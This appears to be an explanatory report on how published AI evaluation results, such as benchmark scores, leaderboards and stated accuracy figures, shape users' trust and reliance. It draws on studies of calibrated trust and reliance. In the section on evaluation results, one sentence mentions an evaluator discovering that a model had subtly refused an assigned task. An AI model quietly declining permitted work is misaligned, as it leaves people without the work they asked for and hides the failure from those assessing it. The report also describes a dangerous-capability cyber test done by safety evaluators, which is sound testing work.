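# How AI evaluation results affect users' trust

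## Background: evaluation results, trust and the claim that links them

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system. Developers, universities, specialist testing firms and government institutes run these tests, both before and after a system is released. Many publish their results, partly to help other people judge how far to depend on the system. Whether this works depends on how readers interpret the results and what they then do.

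Suppose a city official has to decide whether civil servants may use a language model (the kind of text-producing AI system behind chatbots) to draft letters to residents. The supplier says that the model scores 88% on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example and argues that the official learns little from the score, because they cannot tell what it measures, whether it is good, or what it implies for the work.

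MMLU consists of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law, and the model picked the right option on about 88 of every 100 questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reported that untrained online workers scored 34.5% and estimated that experts would score roughly 89.8%. The expert estimate used the score of the 95th-percentile human test-taker where it was available and an educated guess where it was not.

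By that standard the city's model is close to an expert, but its score is unremarkable for late 2026. Several leading models have passed 90%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers report no MMLU score for newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Many tests age this way. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 of them and found that nearly half had become poor at distinguishing between models. The official's number is true, but whether it looks impressive or dated depends on the comparison, and neither comparison shows how well the model handles letters.

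### What evaluations report

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. The evaluator first decides what to measure, then chooses the tasks, the wording of the prompts, and settings such as how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. The model attempts each task, often several times. The evaluator marks the attempts using an answer key, a human grader or, increasingly, another language model, and combines the marks into a result.

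A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, adopt a definition that requires a community of researchers to have taken up the tasks as its shared framework for comparison. People use the term loosely, though, and some call a single test a benchmark but reserve "evaluation" for the whole testing effort.

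An evaluation result is whatever the test reports, such as a score, a rank, a pass or fail, or a written finding. The official's 88% is an accuracy score, the share of tasks the model got right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by benchmark score or by users' votes. Arena (formerly LMArena), for example, ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. A rank doesn't show how far ahead the first-place model is, or whether any model on the list is good at the task. Pass-or-fail results suit jobs that an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) either completes or does not. Written findings can include details that an average can hide. For example, an evaluator who reads the records of failed attempts may discover that the model misread its instructions or subtly refused the task.

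Evaluation results also differ in subject. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs certain tasks. Safety evaluations test how likely a model is to behave in some unwanted way, whether its safeguards hold when testers attack them, or how much it would help someone who set out to do harm. A dangerous-capability test is both, because it measures whether a model can do something that few people want done. The usual assumption that a higher score is better doesn't hold for these tests.

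In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a simulated company network that its designers had deliberately built with no way to break in. The institute tested whether OpenAI's models could find a way in on their own. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the country's cyber security centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. This perfect score is bad news for almost anyone who runs a network, although a security team that wants a tool for probing its own defences might take it as a recommendation. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they would be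 in public use.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they could lose something if it fails. That risk is essential, and most definitions include it in some form. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) quotes the version from management research, "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable". *What Guides Our Choices?* (2024), a study of software developers, uses a common definition of trust in AI that also mentions uncertainty and vulnerability. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that a person who perceives no risk is not trusting anything, so an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. The city official does take a risk, because a resident could lose a benefit payment over a letter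 with the wrong deadline, and the city would be held responsible.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it does what people depend on it to do. Jacovi and colleagues tie it to a "contract", meaning a particular thing the model should do, such as answer correctly or avoid discriminating by race. They want people to name the contract whenever they discuss trust, because a model can fulfill one contract but not another. The task also matters, since a model might write a clear, friendly letter but get the law wrong. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) observes that philosophers and psychologists agree that a person may trust somebody for one job and not for another.

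Trust is a property of the person and trustworthiness is a property of the system, so people can trust a bad system a lot or a good one very little. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when its level matches the system's trustworthiness, and "warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as when a clerk sends, rewrites or discards a letter drafted by a model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. It separates reliance from trust because reliance is behaviour that researchers can observe case by case, whereas trust is a broader impression. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. People can also rely on a system they do not trust. If the city moves all its correspondence to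 the model, a clerk who gravely doubts it will still send out letters that it drafted.

Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI, for reasons set out in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025). For Annette Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their good will, and for Russell Hardin it requires believing that their interests include your own. If a language model has no good will and no interests, people can't trust it in either sense, but can only rely on it as they rely on a lift. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to the official, who has to decide whether the city can rely on the model for its letters, whichever word is used. Users don't observe the distinction either. According to *What Guides Our Choices?*, they attribute intentions to AI tools and feel betrayed when the tools let them down.

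Good will is easier to find in a system's makers than in the system itself. Trusting the makers is separate from trusting the system, since a person may think well of a company and badly of its product, or the reverse. The survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured the two with different questions. Those about the makers included whether respondents trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits. Those about the technology covered how far respondents trusted chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.

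People also trust tests. Jacovi and colleagues describe trusting a model because of its results, without having followed its reasoning, as essentially "trust in the evaluation scheme". They compare it to a patient trusting a doctor because the doctor graduated from a school known for rigorous exams. The patient's trust is well placed only if both the doctor and the exams are good. If the developer ran the MMLU test itself, the official also has to believe the developer in order to believe the 88%.

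### Who reads results, and where

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) map the groups among whom results circulate: AI developers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) divides evaluation by purpose: building a model, choosing one, judging whether it is ready for use, and research. Questions of trust only require distinguishing between engineers, buyers, officials and end users.

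Engineers see evaluation results in technical reports and in their own tests, and mostly want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States, most of them in research or product work, and found that all of them used scores to make this kind of comparison. A bad score could stop a product's release, though a good one did not guarantee it. For academic researchers, a good score was more often enough. One interviewee said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published.

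Buyers, who choose a system for an organisation, see scores in developers' announcements and marketing material, and on leaderboards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two draft guides to AI testing in 2026, and when announcing both it named business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. However, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives technical staff as the primary audience for its guidance on benchmarks.

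Officials include regulators and policymakers. As Dave and colleagues point out, regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they work from leaderboards, technical reports, audits and news of incidents. Policy decisions also increasingly rely on benchmark results, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). These results now have to support claims about capability, risk and readiness for deployment, among other things. The official with the letters is also a buyer, and is unlikely to decide alone. Samson and colleagues found that in Amsterdam, engineers, product owners and policymakers may all take part in choosing a model.

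End users come across scores on leaderboards or, indirectly, in news coverage. Dave and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as a credence good, which is what economists call something whose quality a buyer cannot directly assess. Scores serve as a proxy for those capabilities, and the researchers assume that consumers weigh published scores against their own experience of the system. A performance figure may also appear beside the system's advice. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers on people who decide with AI help, on tasks ranging from loan approval to medical diagnosis. It lists performance figures among the aids that can help people judge a prediction. The resident who opens the city's letter, however, will probably never see the 88% figure.

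*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting results in a common format, starts from the fact that such groups ask different questions about the same evidence. An engineer may want to know whether a score of 88 is up from last month, while the clerk needs to know whether the draft on the screen is right.

### The claim and its five premises

Public bodies often mention testing and trust together. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) recommends thorough assessment "to build trust and encourage adoption", and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants shared ways of understanding AI systems for similar reasons. Taken literally, both aim to increase trust, but some systems are trusted more than they deserve, and a good test of such a system should lower trust in it. The claim worth defending is that publishing a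 system's results leads people to trust it as much as it deserves. The Network's guide does not explain how this would happen, and it places the interpretation of results outside its scope.

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true.

1. Trust moves in proportion to the result. The official should trust a model that scores 88% somewhat more than one that scores 80%, other things being equal, and should not switch allegiance over half a point because it changes which model is in first place. A worrying safety result should bring trust down.

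2. Changed trust leads to better reliance on individual answers. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that 88 drafts in every 100 are sound. A clerk who trusts the model enough to send everything sends 12 faulty letters, and a clerk who distrusts it enough to redo everything wastes 88 good drafts. To do better than both, the clerk has to accept the sound drafts and catch the faulty ones.

3. The result carries over to the reader's own task. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in English. The official needs letters, in Amsterdam's case in Dutch, about the circumstances of particular residents.

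4. The reader has good reason to believe the result. That depends on who ran the test and what they stood to gain, and on whether the model had already met the questions in its training data.

5. The reader can tell what the result means for the decision. Someone has to get from 88% to a yes, a no, or a yes on condition that a civil servant checks every letter, and that takes some idea of what would count as good enough.

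Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The official may understand the figure and have good reason to believe it, even though the test measured the wrong skill. A misreading can also lead to a good decision by luck. An official who takes 88% to mean that 88 letters in 100 will be correct may approve a model that happens to write excellent letters, but would also have approved a bad model with the same score.

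## What it means for trust to fit a result

The official who misreads 88% but happens to approve a good model trusts it about as much as it deserves, though for a bad reason. That trust is calibrated but not warranted. Researchers first studied how much people trust machines, and later studied why.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The idea of calibrated trust predates language models. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Muir's 1987 model of how people adjust their trust in decision aids. Lee and See (2004) developed it in *Trust in Automation*, a review that opens with accidents in which people relied too heavily on automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty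 malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Other people made the opposite mistake, such as the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See graph trust against a system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and what they call distrust below it. A suspicious temperament doesn't make a person's trust calibrated. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high for complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. One possible explanation, which they say needs more research, is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine.

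Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the official would trust a model that scores 60% almost as much as one that scores 88%, their resolution is poor. Publishing scores does little to help such a reader, even if their trust happens to be about right for the model in question.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. An official whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the model to phrase a letter politely but not to work out the deadline in it. Trust with high temporal specificity would change when the supplier replaced the model with a new version. A single overall score supports neither kind, because it describes the whole system as it was on the day of the test.

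It is hard to tell when trust matches capability, because capability may be reported as a percentage while trust is usually measured with a questionnaire. No rule establishes which point on a seven-point scale corresponds to 88 sound letters in 100. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust in the research they reviewed. It is usually easier to show that someone's trust rises and falls with a system's quality than to show that the level of trust is exactly right.

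### Contracts and warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep some contract. They borrow an example from Robert Hoffman, who is positive that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones. On their account, he trusts it to keep one contract and distrusts it to keep another, so no single level of trust describes his attitude. The researchers suggest the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, such as accuracy, privacy and non-discrimination, as a source of contracts worth stating.

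Whether trust is warranted depends on what causes it. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good models and polished interfaces, so a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface will often be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much. That trust is therefore unwarranted, even if it often turns out to be right.

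The same test works on reports. Suppose a supplier sends the official a report saying that its model writes 88 sound letters in every 100. A salesperson made the figure up without any testing, but it happens to be correct. The official believes it and trusts the model exactly as much as it deserves. If the model had produced only 60 sound letters, the salesperson would still have written 88, and the official would have trusted the model just as much. The trust is therefore calibrated but unwarranted, because it matches the model's performance only by coincidence.

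Trust can also be warranted but badly calibrated. An honest laboratory might mark so strictly that every model scores ten points lower than it would on the city's own letters. An official who took those scores at face value would rightly trust better models more, but would trust all of them too little. Jacovi and colleagues do not separate the two ideas, and mention "calibrated" as another word people use for warranted trust. The separation is useful, though, because the strict laboratory needs to correct its scale, while the salesperson needs to run a test.

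Sociologists would tend to say that the lucky official lost nothing, since according to Jacovi and colleagues they count trust between people as justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues prefer a causal standard for AI, where bad intentions and bad luck are less of a complication. The choice of standard starts to matter when the supplier updates the model, or sends a second invented report about a worse one, which the official will also believe.

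Researchers have proposed measuring warranted trust by recording how much people trust a model, then handicapping the model, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and recording their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust was warranted. Experiments that change only the stated accuracy instead test whether people respond to the number.

### Whether tests are enough

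A published score can produce warranted trust only if the model's quality affects its answers, the answers determine the score, and the score affects the reader. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a system's outward behaviour "extrinsic". "Intrinsic" trust comes from understanding how the system reasons and recognising that as a sensible way to do the job. Extrinsic trust can seem second best, since someone who sees only the score doesn't know why the model passed. Many institutions and researchers have said trust in AI requires interpretability, meaning some understanding of a model's inner workings.

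Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that behavioural tests are enough. Trusting a model with a contract means predicting how it will behave on the tasks and data the contract covers, and anyone who can run the model whenever they like can test it on those tasks. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but gradually learn to trust the device. Shen also argues that inspection alone is not enough for complex systems, since programmers can read every line of a large program and still have to run it to find out whether it works.

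This is a good argument about people who can run the model on the right cases. Jacovi and colleagues accept that behaviour can ground trust, but only if the evaluation's cases resemble the ones the user will encounter, those cases don't change much over time, and a good score means that the model can meet the contract. Shen discusses similar conditions. Testers with plenty of data from the contract can estimate performance directly, but without such data they have to infer it from other tests. A medical model that does well on data from one hospital may do badly at another. Shen also grants that testing can take enormous effort in practice.

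Moreover, the official has never run the model and has only a report of someone else's tests. Shen's objection shows that the official can do without an explanation of how the model works, but not that they can do without good reasons to believe the report and to think it applies to the city's letters.

### From trusting a system to relying on an answer

An official whose trust is both calibrated and warranted knows how much to trust the model in general, but the clerk has to decide whether to rely on a particular draft. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), good results depend on the model's accuracy and on whether users can tell when to override it. General trust may not change what people do. In a 1994 experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability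 but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Researchers define appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed applied this definition in three ways. Ten looked only at whether the final decision followed right advice and avoided wrong advice. Ten used a stricter method that also records what people thought before they saw the advice. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

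The stricter method comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A clerk who would have answered "yes" anyway has not relied on an AI that also answers "yes", or at least nobody can tell. So they count only cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. They then calculate two proportions:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer;
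- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A perfect decision-maker would always switch to right advice and always resist wrong advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a program's advice. The program was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right half the time and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants who saw only the advice switched to right answers 30% of the time and resisted wrong ones 72% of the time. Those who also saw which words had influenced the program switched to right answers 39% of the time, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They resisted wrong answers 69% of the time, which was not significantly different.

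Average trust in the program was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between reported attitudes and behaviour, but one is a poor substitute for the other.

How often people follow an AI's advice is also a poor guide to whether their trust fits its results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Every decision is right if the person overrides the AI only when it is wrong and corrects each error, but only a third are right if the person overrides it only when it is right.

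A person who spots a wrong answer may also still not know the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people who classify images into 1,000 categories and can always tell whether the AI is correct. Both have near-perfect reliance, meaning that they accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but because they follow different strategies, their expected accuracy is 82% for one and 55% for the other. This problem does not arise with yes-or-no questions, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one.

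### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

Suppose the city tries an AI that gives yes-or-no advice on whether residents qualify for a housing allowance. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and a clerk working alone is right in 70%. Their errors are independent, so the clerk is no more likely to err on cases the AI gets wrong than on any others. In 100 typical cases, the results are as follows.

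| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI right | 56 | 24 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 |

The clerk and the AI agree in 62 cases, including 6 in which both are wrong. In the other 38, the AI is right in 24 and the clerk in 14. The clerk would get 70 decisions right by ignoring the AI, 80 by always following it, and 94 by always choosing correctly between the AI's answer and their own.

Suppose the clerk follows the AI in 29 of the 38 disagreements, 18 times when it is right and 11 times when it is wrong. The clerk keeps their own answer in the other 9 and is right in 3 of them, which makes 56 + 18 + 3 = 77 right decisions. The AI alone gets more right, so the clerk would apparently do better to follow it more. Yet the clerk accepted 11 wrong answers and rejected only 6 right ones, which looks like a reason to follow it less.

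In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) find this contradiction in published experiments and trace it to a definition that mixes up how often people follow an AI with how well they choose when to follow it. Their alternative begins with the reliance level, the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. For the clerk, it is 29 out of 38, or 76%.

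They then compare the clerk's score with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would get:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always ignoring it, which is 80.
- The benchmark is the best possible score given the information available in each case. If the case files always reveal who is right, it is 94.
- The constrained benchmark is the best possible score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the clerk does. Such a person would accept all 24 right answers and only 5 wrong ones, and get 56 + 24 + 9 = 89.

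The clerk loses 94 − 89 = 5 decisions by following the AI too often overall, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The remaining 89 − 77 = 12 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 14, which gives 0.36 and 0.86. The total exceeds 1 because the clerk did worse than the baseline. The clerk shows no skill at choosing when to follow the AI, because someone who picked 29 of the 38 disagreements at random would also accept about 18 right answers and 11 wrong ones.

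Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean relying on an AI more than the rational level, which is 24 out of 38 in this example. Most of the field uses the word to mean accepting a single wrong answer, but a person can accept many wrong answers without exceeding that level. Guo and colleagues also measure losses in the value of the decisions, so following an AI too often causes only a small loss when the AI is nearly as good as the person.

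The measure changes how at least one well-known experiment is interpreted. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not observably improve their performance, and the researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

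The size of that loss depends on the benchmark, which is hard to establish when every question is a different text. The main calculation uses a high benchmark because it assumes a rational person could know the right choice for each question in the data. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

Explanations had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data. The explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If an AI is right in most disagreements, people who follow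 it more often make more right decisions, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes.

### What an average score can do for reliance

To get 94 decisions right in the example, the clerk needs information in each case that shows whether the AI or the clerk is right. Average accuracy can't show this because it is the same for every case. A clerk who knows only that the AI is 80% accurate and the clerk 70% should follow the AI in all 38 disagreements, because it is right in about 63% of them. This clerk gets 80 decisions right and accepts all 20 of the AI's errors. Following the AI in a random 63% of disagreements, to match the odds, would lower the total to about 76. Schemmer and colleagues also advise that when errors follow no detectable pattern, people should always follow the AI if it is better on average and never if it is worse.

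Some definitions would still count this clerk's reliance as excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several possible tests. One is whether people accept advice more often than the system is right. The clerk fails this test by accepting all the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. Another is whether people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The clerk passes this one because they accept both every time. The clerk had no better option, but neither test measures that.

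A clerk who knows their own accuracy therefore needs only the AI's average accuracy to choose a default. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance through this comparison: people should rely on a system where it is more accurate than they are. If the errors are independent, an AI with a higher average than the clerk's is right more often than the clerk when they disagree. A clerk who is right 70% of the time and knows only the averages should follow an AI that is right 71% of the time in every disagreement, just as they should follow one that is right 95% of the time. The clerk's trust may rise gradually with the AI's score, but their best choice switches from keeping their own answer to taking the AI's once its score passes theirs.

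An inaccurate score can therefore lead to worse decisions. If the AI is really right in only 65% of the city's cases, it is right in about 44% of its disagreements with the clerk. A clerk who still believes the 80% score and always follows the AI gets 65 of every 100 decisions right, five fewer than they would by ignoring it. An answer of just "yes" or "no" would not alert them to the problem.

The two averages also don't determine how much the clerk and the AI could achieve together. The figure of 94 assumes that their errors are independent. If the AI failed only on cases that the clerk also got wrong, always picking the better answer would give 80, the same as the AI alone. If they never failed on the same case, it would give 100. Jacovi and colleagues make a related point with a model that does no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no task. If it is more accurate for some groups of people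 than for others, and users know which, they can reasonably trust it for those groups. The researchers argue that users need access to the patterns that separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

A clerk may already know one such pattern, which is which cases they find difficult. Suppose they feel sure in half the cases and get 90% of those right, and guess in the other half and get 50% right. Their average is still 70%. If the AI is right 80% of the time in both halves, the clerk should keep their own answer when sure and take the AI's when guessing. That gives 45 + 40 = 85 right decisions out of 100, five more than following the AI every time. The clerk can use the AI's average score to judge how confident to be before overriding it. The same rule also limits the damage if the score is wrong. With an AI that is really 65% accurate, the clerk would still make between 77 and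 78 right decisions.

Another reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, gives slight evidence of this. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy beside its answer had less discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words, and about the same reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI was better than they were. But the AI outperformed people so consistently in that task that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from human judgement. The clerk's rule also works only if the clerk's confidence is accurate. A clerk who feels sure of everything will override the AI in all 38 disagreements, whatever its score.

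## How a stated accuracy figure changes trust

The first premise is that trust moves in proportion to the result. This is hard to check in ordinary use because a model with a higher score usually gives better answers too, and people may be responding to the answers rather than to the score. An experiment has to change the stated accuracy while keeping the answers the same.

### The same predictions under different figures

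Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this with predictions about speed dates. They recruited 1,994 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for short paid online jobs. Each participant read details of about 40 real speed dates, such as how one dater had rated the other's attractiveness and intelligence, and predicted whether the dater who gave the ratings would want a second meeting. The participant then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their own.

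Before they began, participants in four groups read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, depending on their group. A fifth group read no figure. The researchers had trained four classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories, much simpler than today's language models) that actually achieved these accuracies on 500 other speed daters. All four made identical predictions for the 40 cases in the experiment, so if people followed the 95% model more than the 60% model, the stated figure was the reason.

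Yin and colleagues measured trust mainly by what people did. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopts the model's answer. Suppose a participant at first disagrees with the model in 8 of 20 cases and switches to its answer in 2 of those 8. The switch fraction is 2/8, or 25%. The agreement fraction is (12 + 2)/20, or 70%, but the participant would have given 12 of those 14 answers without the model.

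Higher stated accuracy made people follow the model more. It accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants in switching (eta squared, η² = 0.061), 4% in agreement (η² = 0.036) and 5% in self-reported trust on a ten-point scale (η² = 0.049). With so many participants, these effects are very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the variation in how readily people took the advice came from other factors.

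Trust also rose unevenly with the figure. People who read 90% or 95% followed the model more than everyone else did, but those who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who read no figure. Nobody read a figure between 70% and 90%, so the experiment cannot show whether trust climbs steeply across that range or jumps at a figure people regard as good. The city official is comparing models that score 80% and 88%, both in that range.

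Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer, on top of a flat $1.50, had no detectable effect on how far they followed the model. Yin and colleagues warn that the result might change when the stakes are much higher, such as when a doctor makes decisions about a patient's life.

People choosing between systems may use a stated accuracy figure differently from people who are given one system. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Stated accuracy, the size of the training data set and the source of the algorithm were among the properties that mattered most to them. Participants less often considered whether the training data was relevant, which a buyer needs to know before applying the accuracy figure to a new task.

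### After people have seen the model at work

Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, a screen showed participants how accurate they and the model had been on the first 20 cases. The model's observed accuracy was 80% for everyone. On the next 20 cases, stated accuracy still affected how often people switched, but the effect size (η²) fell from 0.061 to 0.014. The detectable differences were now mainly between people who had read 60% and those who had read 90% or 95%.

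It makes sense for the figure to lose some influence, but not all, because 20 cases are weak evidence. If the cases resemble those in the earlier test, a model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time. A model that is right 70% of the time will get 16 or more right about 24% of the time. Someone who has seen 16 correct predictions can't easily tell which of the two models they have, so the earlier test should still count.

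A user who sees a model score 55% on 20 cases has good reason to stop believing a stated accuracy of 90%, because a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 less than once in 10,000 attempts. Yin and colleagues tested this with 757 new participants, who read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. The model then scored 55% on the first 20 cases for some participants and 100% for others. Before participants saw the score, those who had read the higher figure followed the model more. Afterwards, this effect persisted among those who had seen 100% but was no longer detectable among those who had seen 55%.

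However, the effect reappeared in a further experiment with 1,042 people. The stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the accuracy people observed on the first 20 cases was 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone saw the same predictions on the last 20 cases. People followed the model more if it had done well on the first 20, whatever figure they had read, but the figure also had a substantial effect at every level of observed accuracy, including 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment missed the remaining effect because the gap between its stated figures, 60% and 90%, was too small. If they are right, some people kept giving weight to a 90% figure that their own experience had made very unlikely.

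Agreement with the model rose in every group from the first half to the second, even among people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. If they had judged the model against its stated accuracy, they should have trusted it less. The researchers' best explanation is that people compared the model's score with their own, which was lower for all but 68 of the 1,994 participants on the first 20 cases. The clerk needs to make the same comparison when deciding whether to follow an AI by default. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest that people try a task themselves before using a model for it.

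The exception was people who had read that the model was 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, and had scored below 55% themselves. The model had still outperformed them, so they should have trusted it more. Their agreement fraction rose by 1.7 percentage points, their switch fraction fell by 1.2 percentage points, and their reported trust fell by about a third of a point out of ten, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Falling so far short of its stated accuracy apparently kept the model from gaining more of their trust, though their trust did not measurably drop below its starting level. This exploratory analysis was not planned in advance, and the subgroup was small.

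Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated much of this with 1,224 people and the same kind of task, again using ordinary classifiers. Participants saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% and later an observed accuracy of 55% or 95%. Each prediction also came with a confidence score, which had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model. Among participants whose model was 55% accurate in the first half, a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% raised the switch fraction by only 5.5 percentage points before they learned the observed accuracy. Participants working alone got only 53.6% of the first 20 cases right, so going by the stated 90%, most would have done best to follow the model every time.

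Once people had seen the model's results, those results mattered far more than the stated figure. Rechkemmer and Yin measured each effect as the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals typically differ. For switching, observed accuracy had an effect of 0.75 and stated accuracy had an effect of 0.19. A higher stated accuracy made people switch more only if observed accuracy was also high. The researchers worry that people rely too heavily on what they see in a handful of cases. That concern is fair for a lucky or unlucky run, but luck alone would rarely produce the gap here, between 11 and 19 correct predictions out of 20.

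### Low figures and prior expectations

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), stating even a low accuracy figure often increased people's trust in a classifier. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a simple linear classifier that was 87% accurate. They were right 51.1% of the time when working alone, which is no better than chance, 61.9% when they saw the classifier's answers, and 74.6% when they also read that it was 87% accurate.

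Lai and Tan then told other participants that the same classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, all of which were false. They measured trust as the share of the classifier's answers that people followed, and it fell only slightly as the stated figure fell. Even people who were told 50% followed the classifier significantly more than people who were given no figure. Half the reviews were fake, so a classifier with 50% accuracy would be no more useful than a coin toss. Following it helped these participants only because its real accuracy was higher.

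Explaining the percentage in a few words removed most of the effect. Some participants read that an accuracy of 50% meant the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times". They followed it about 10% less than those who read only the percentage, and not significantly more than those who read no figure. This suggests that many people had not worked out what the percentage meant. Lai and Tan also found that highlighting random words in a review made people follow the classifier more, so perhaps any technical-looking detail makes an answer more convincing.

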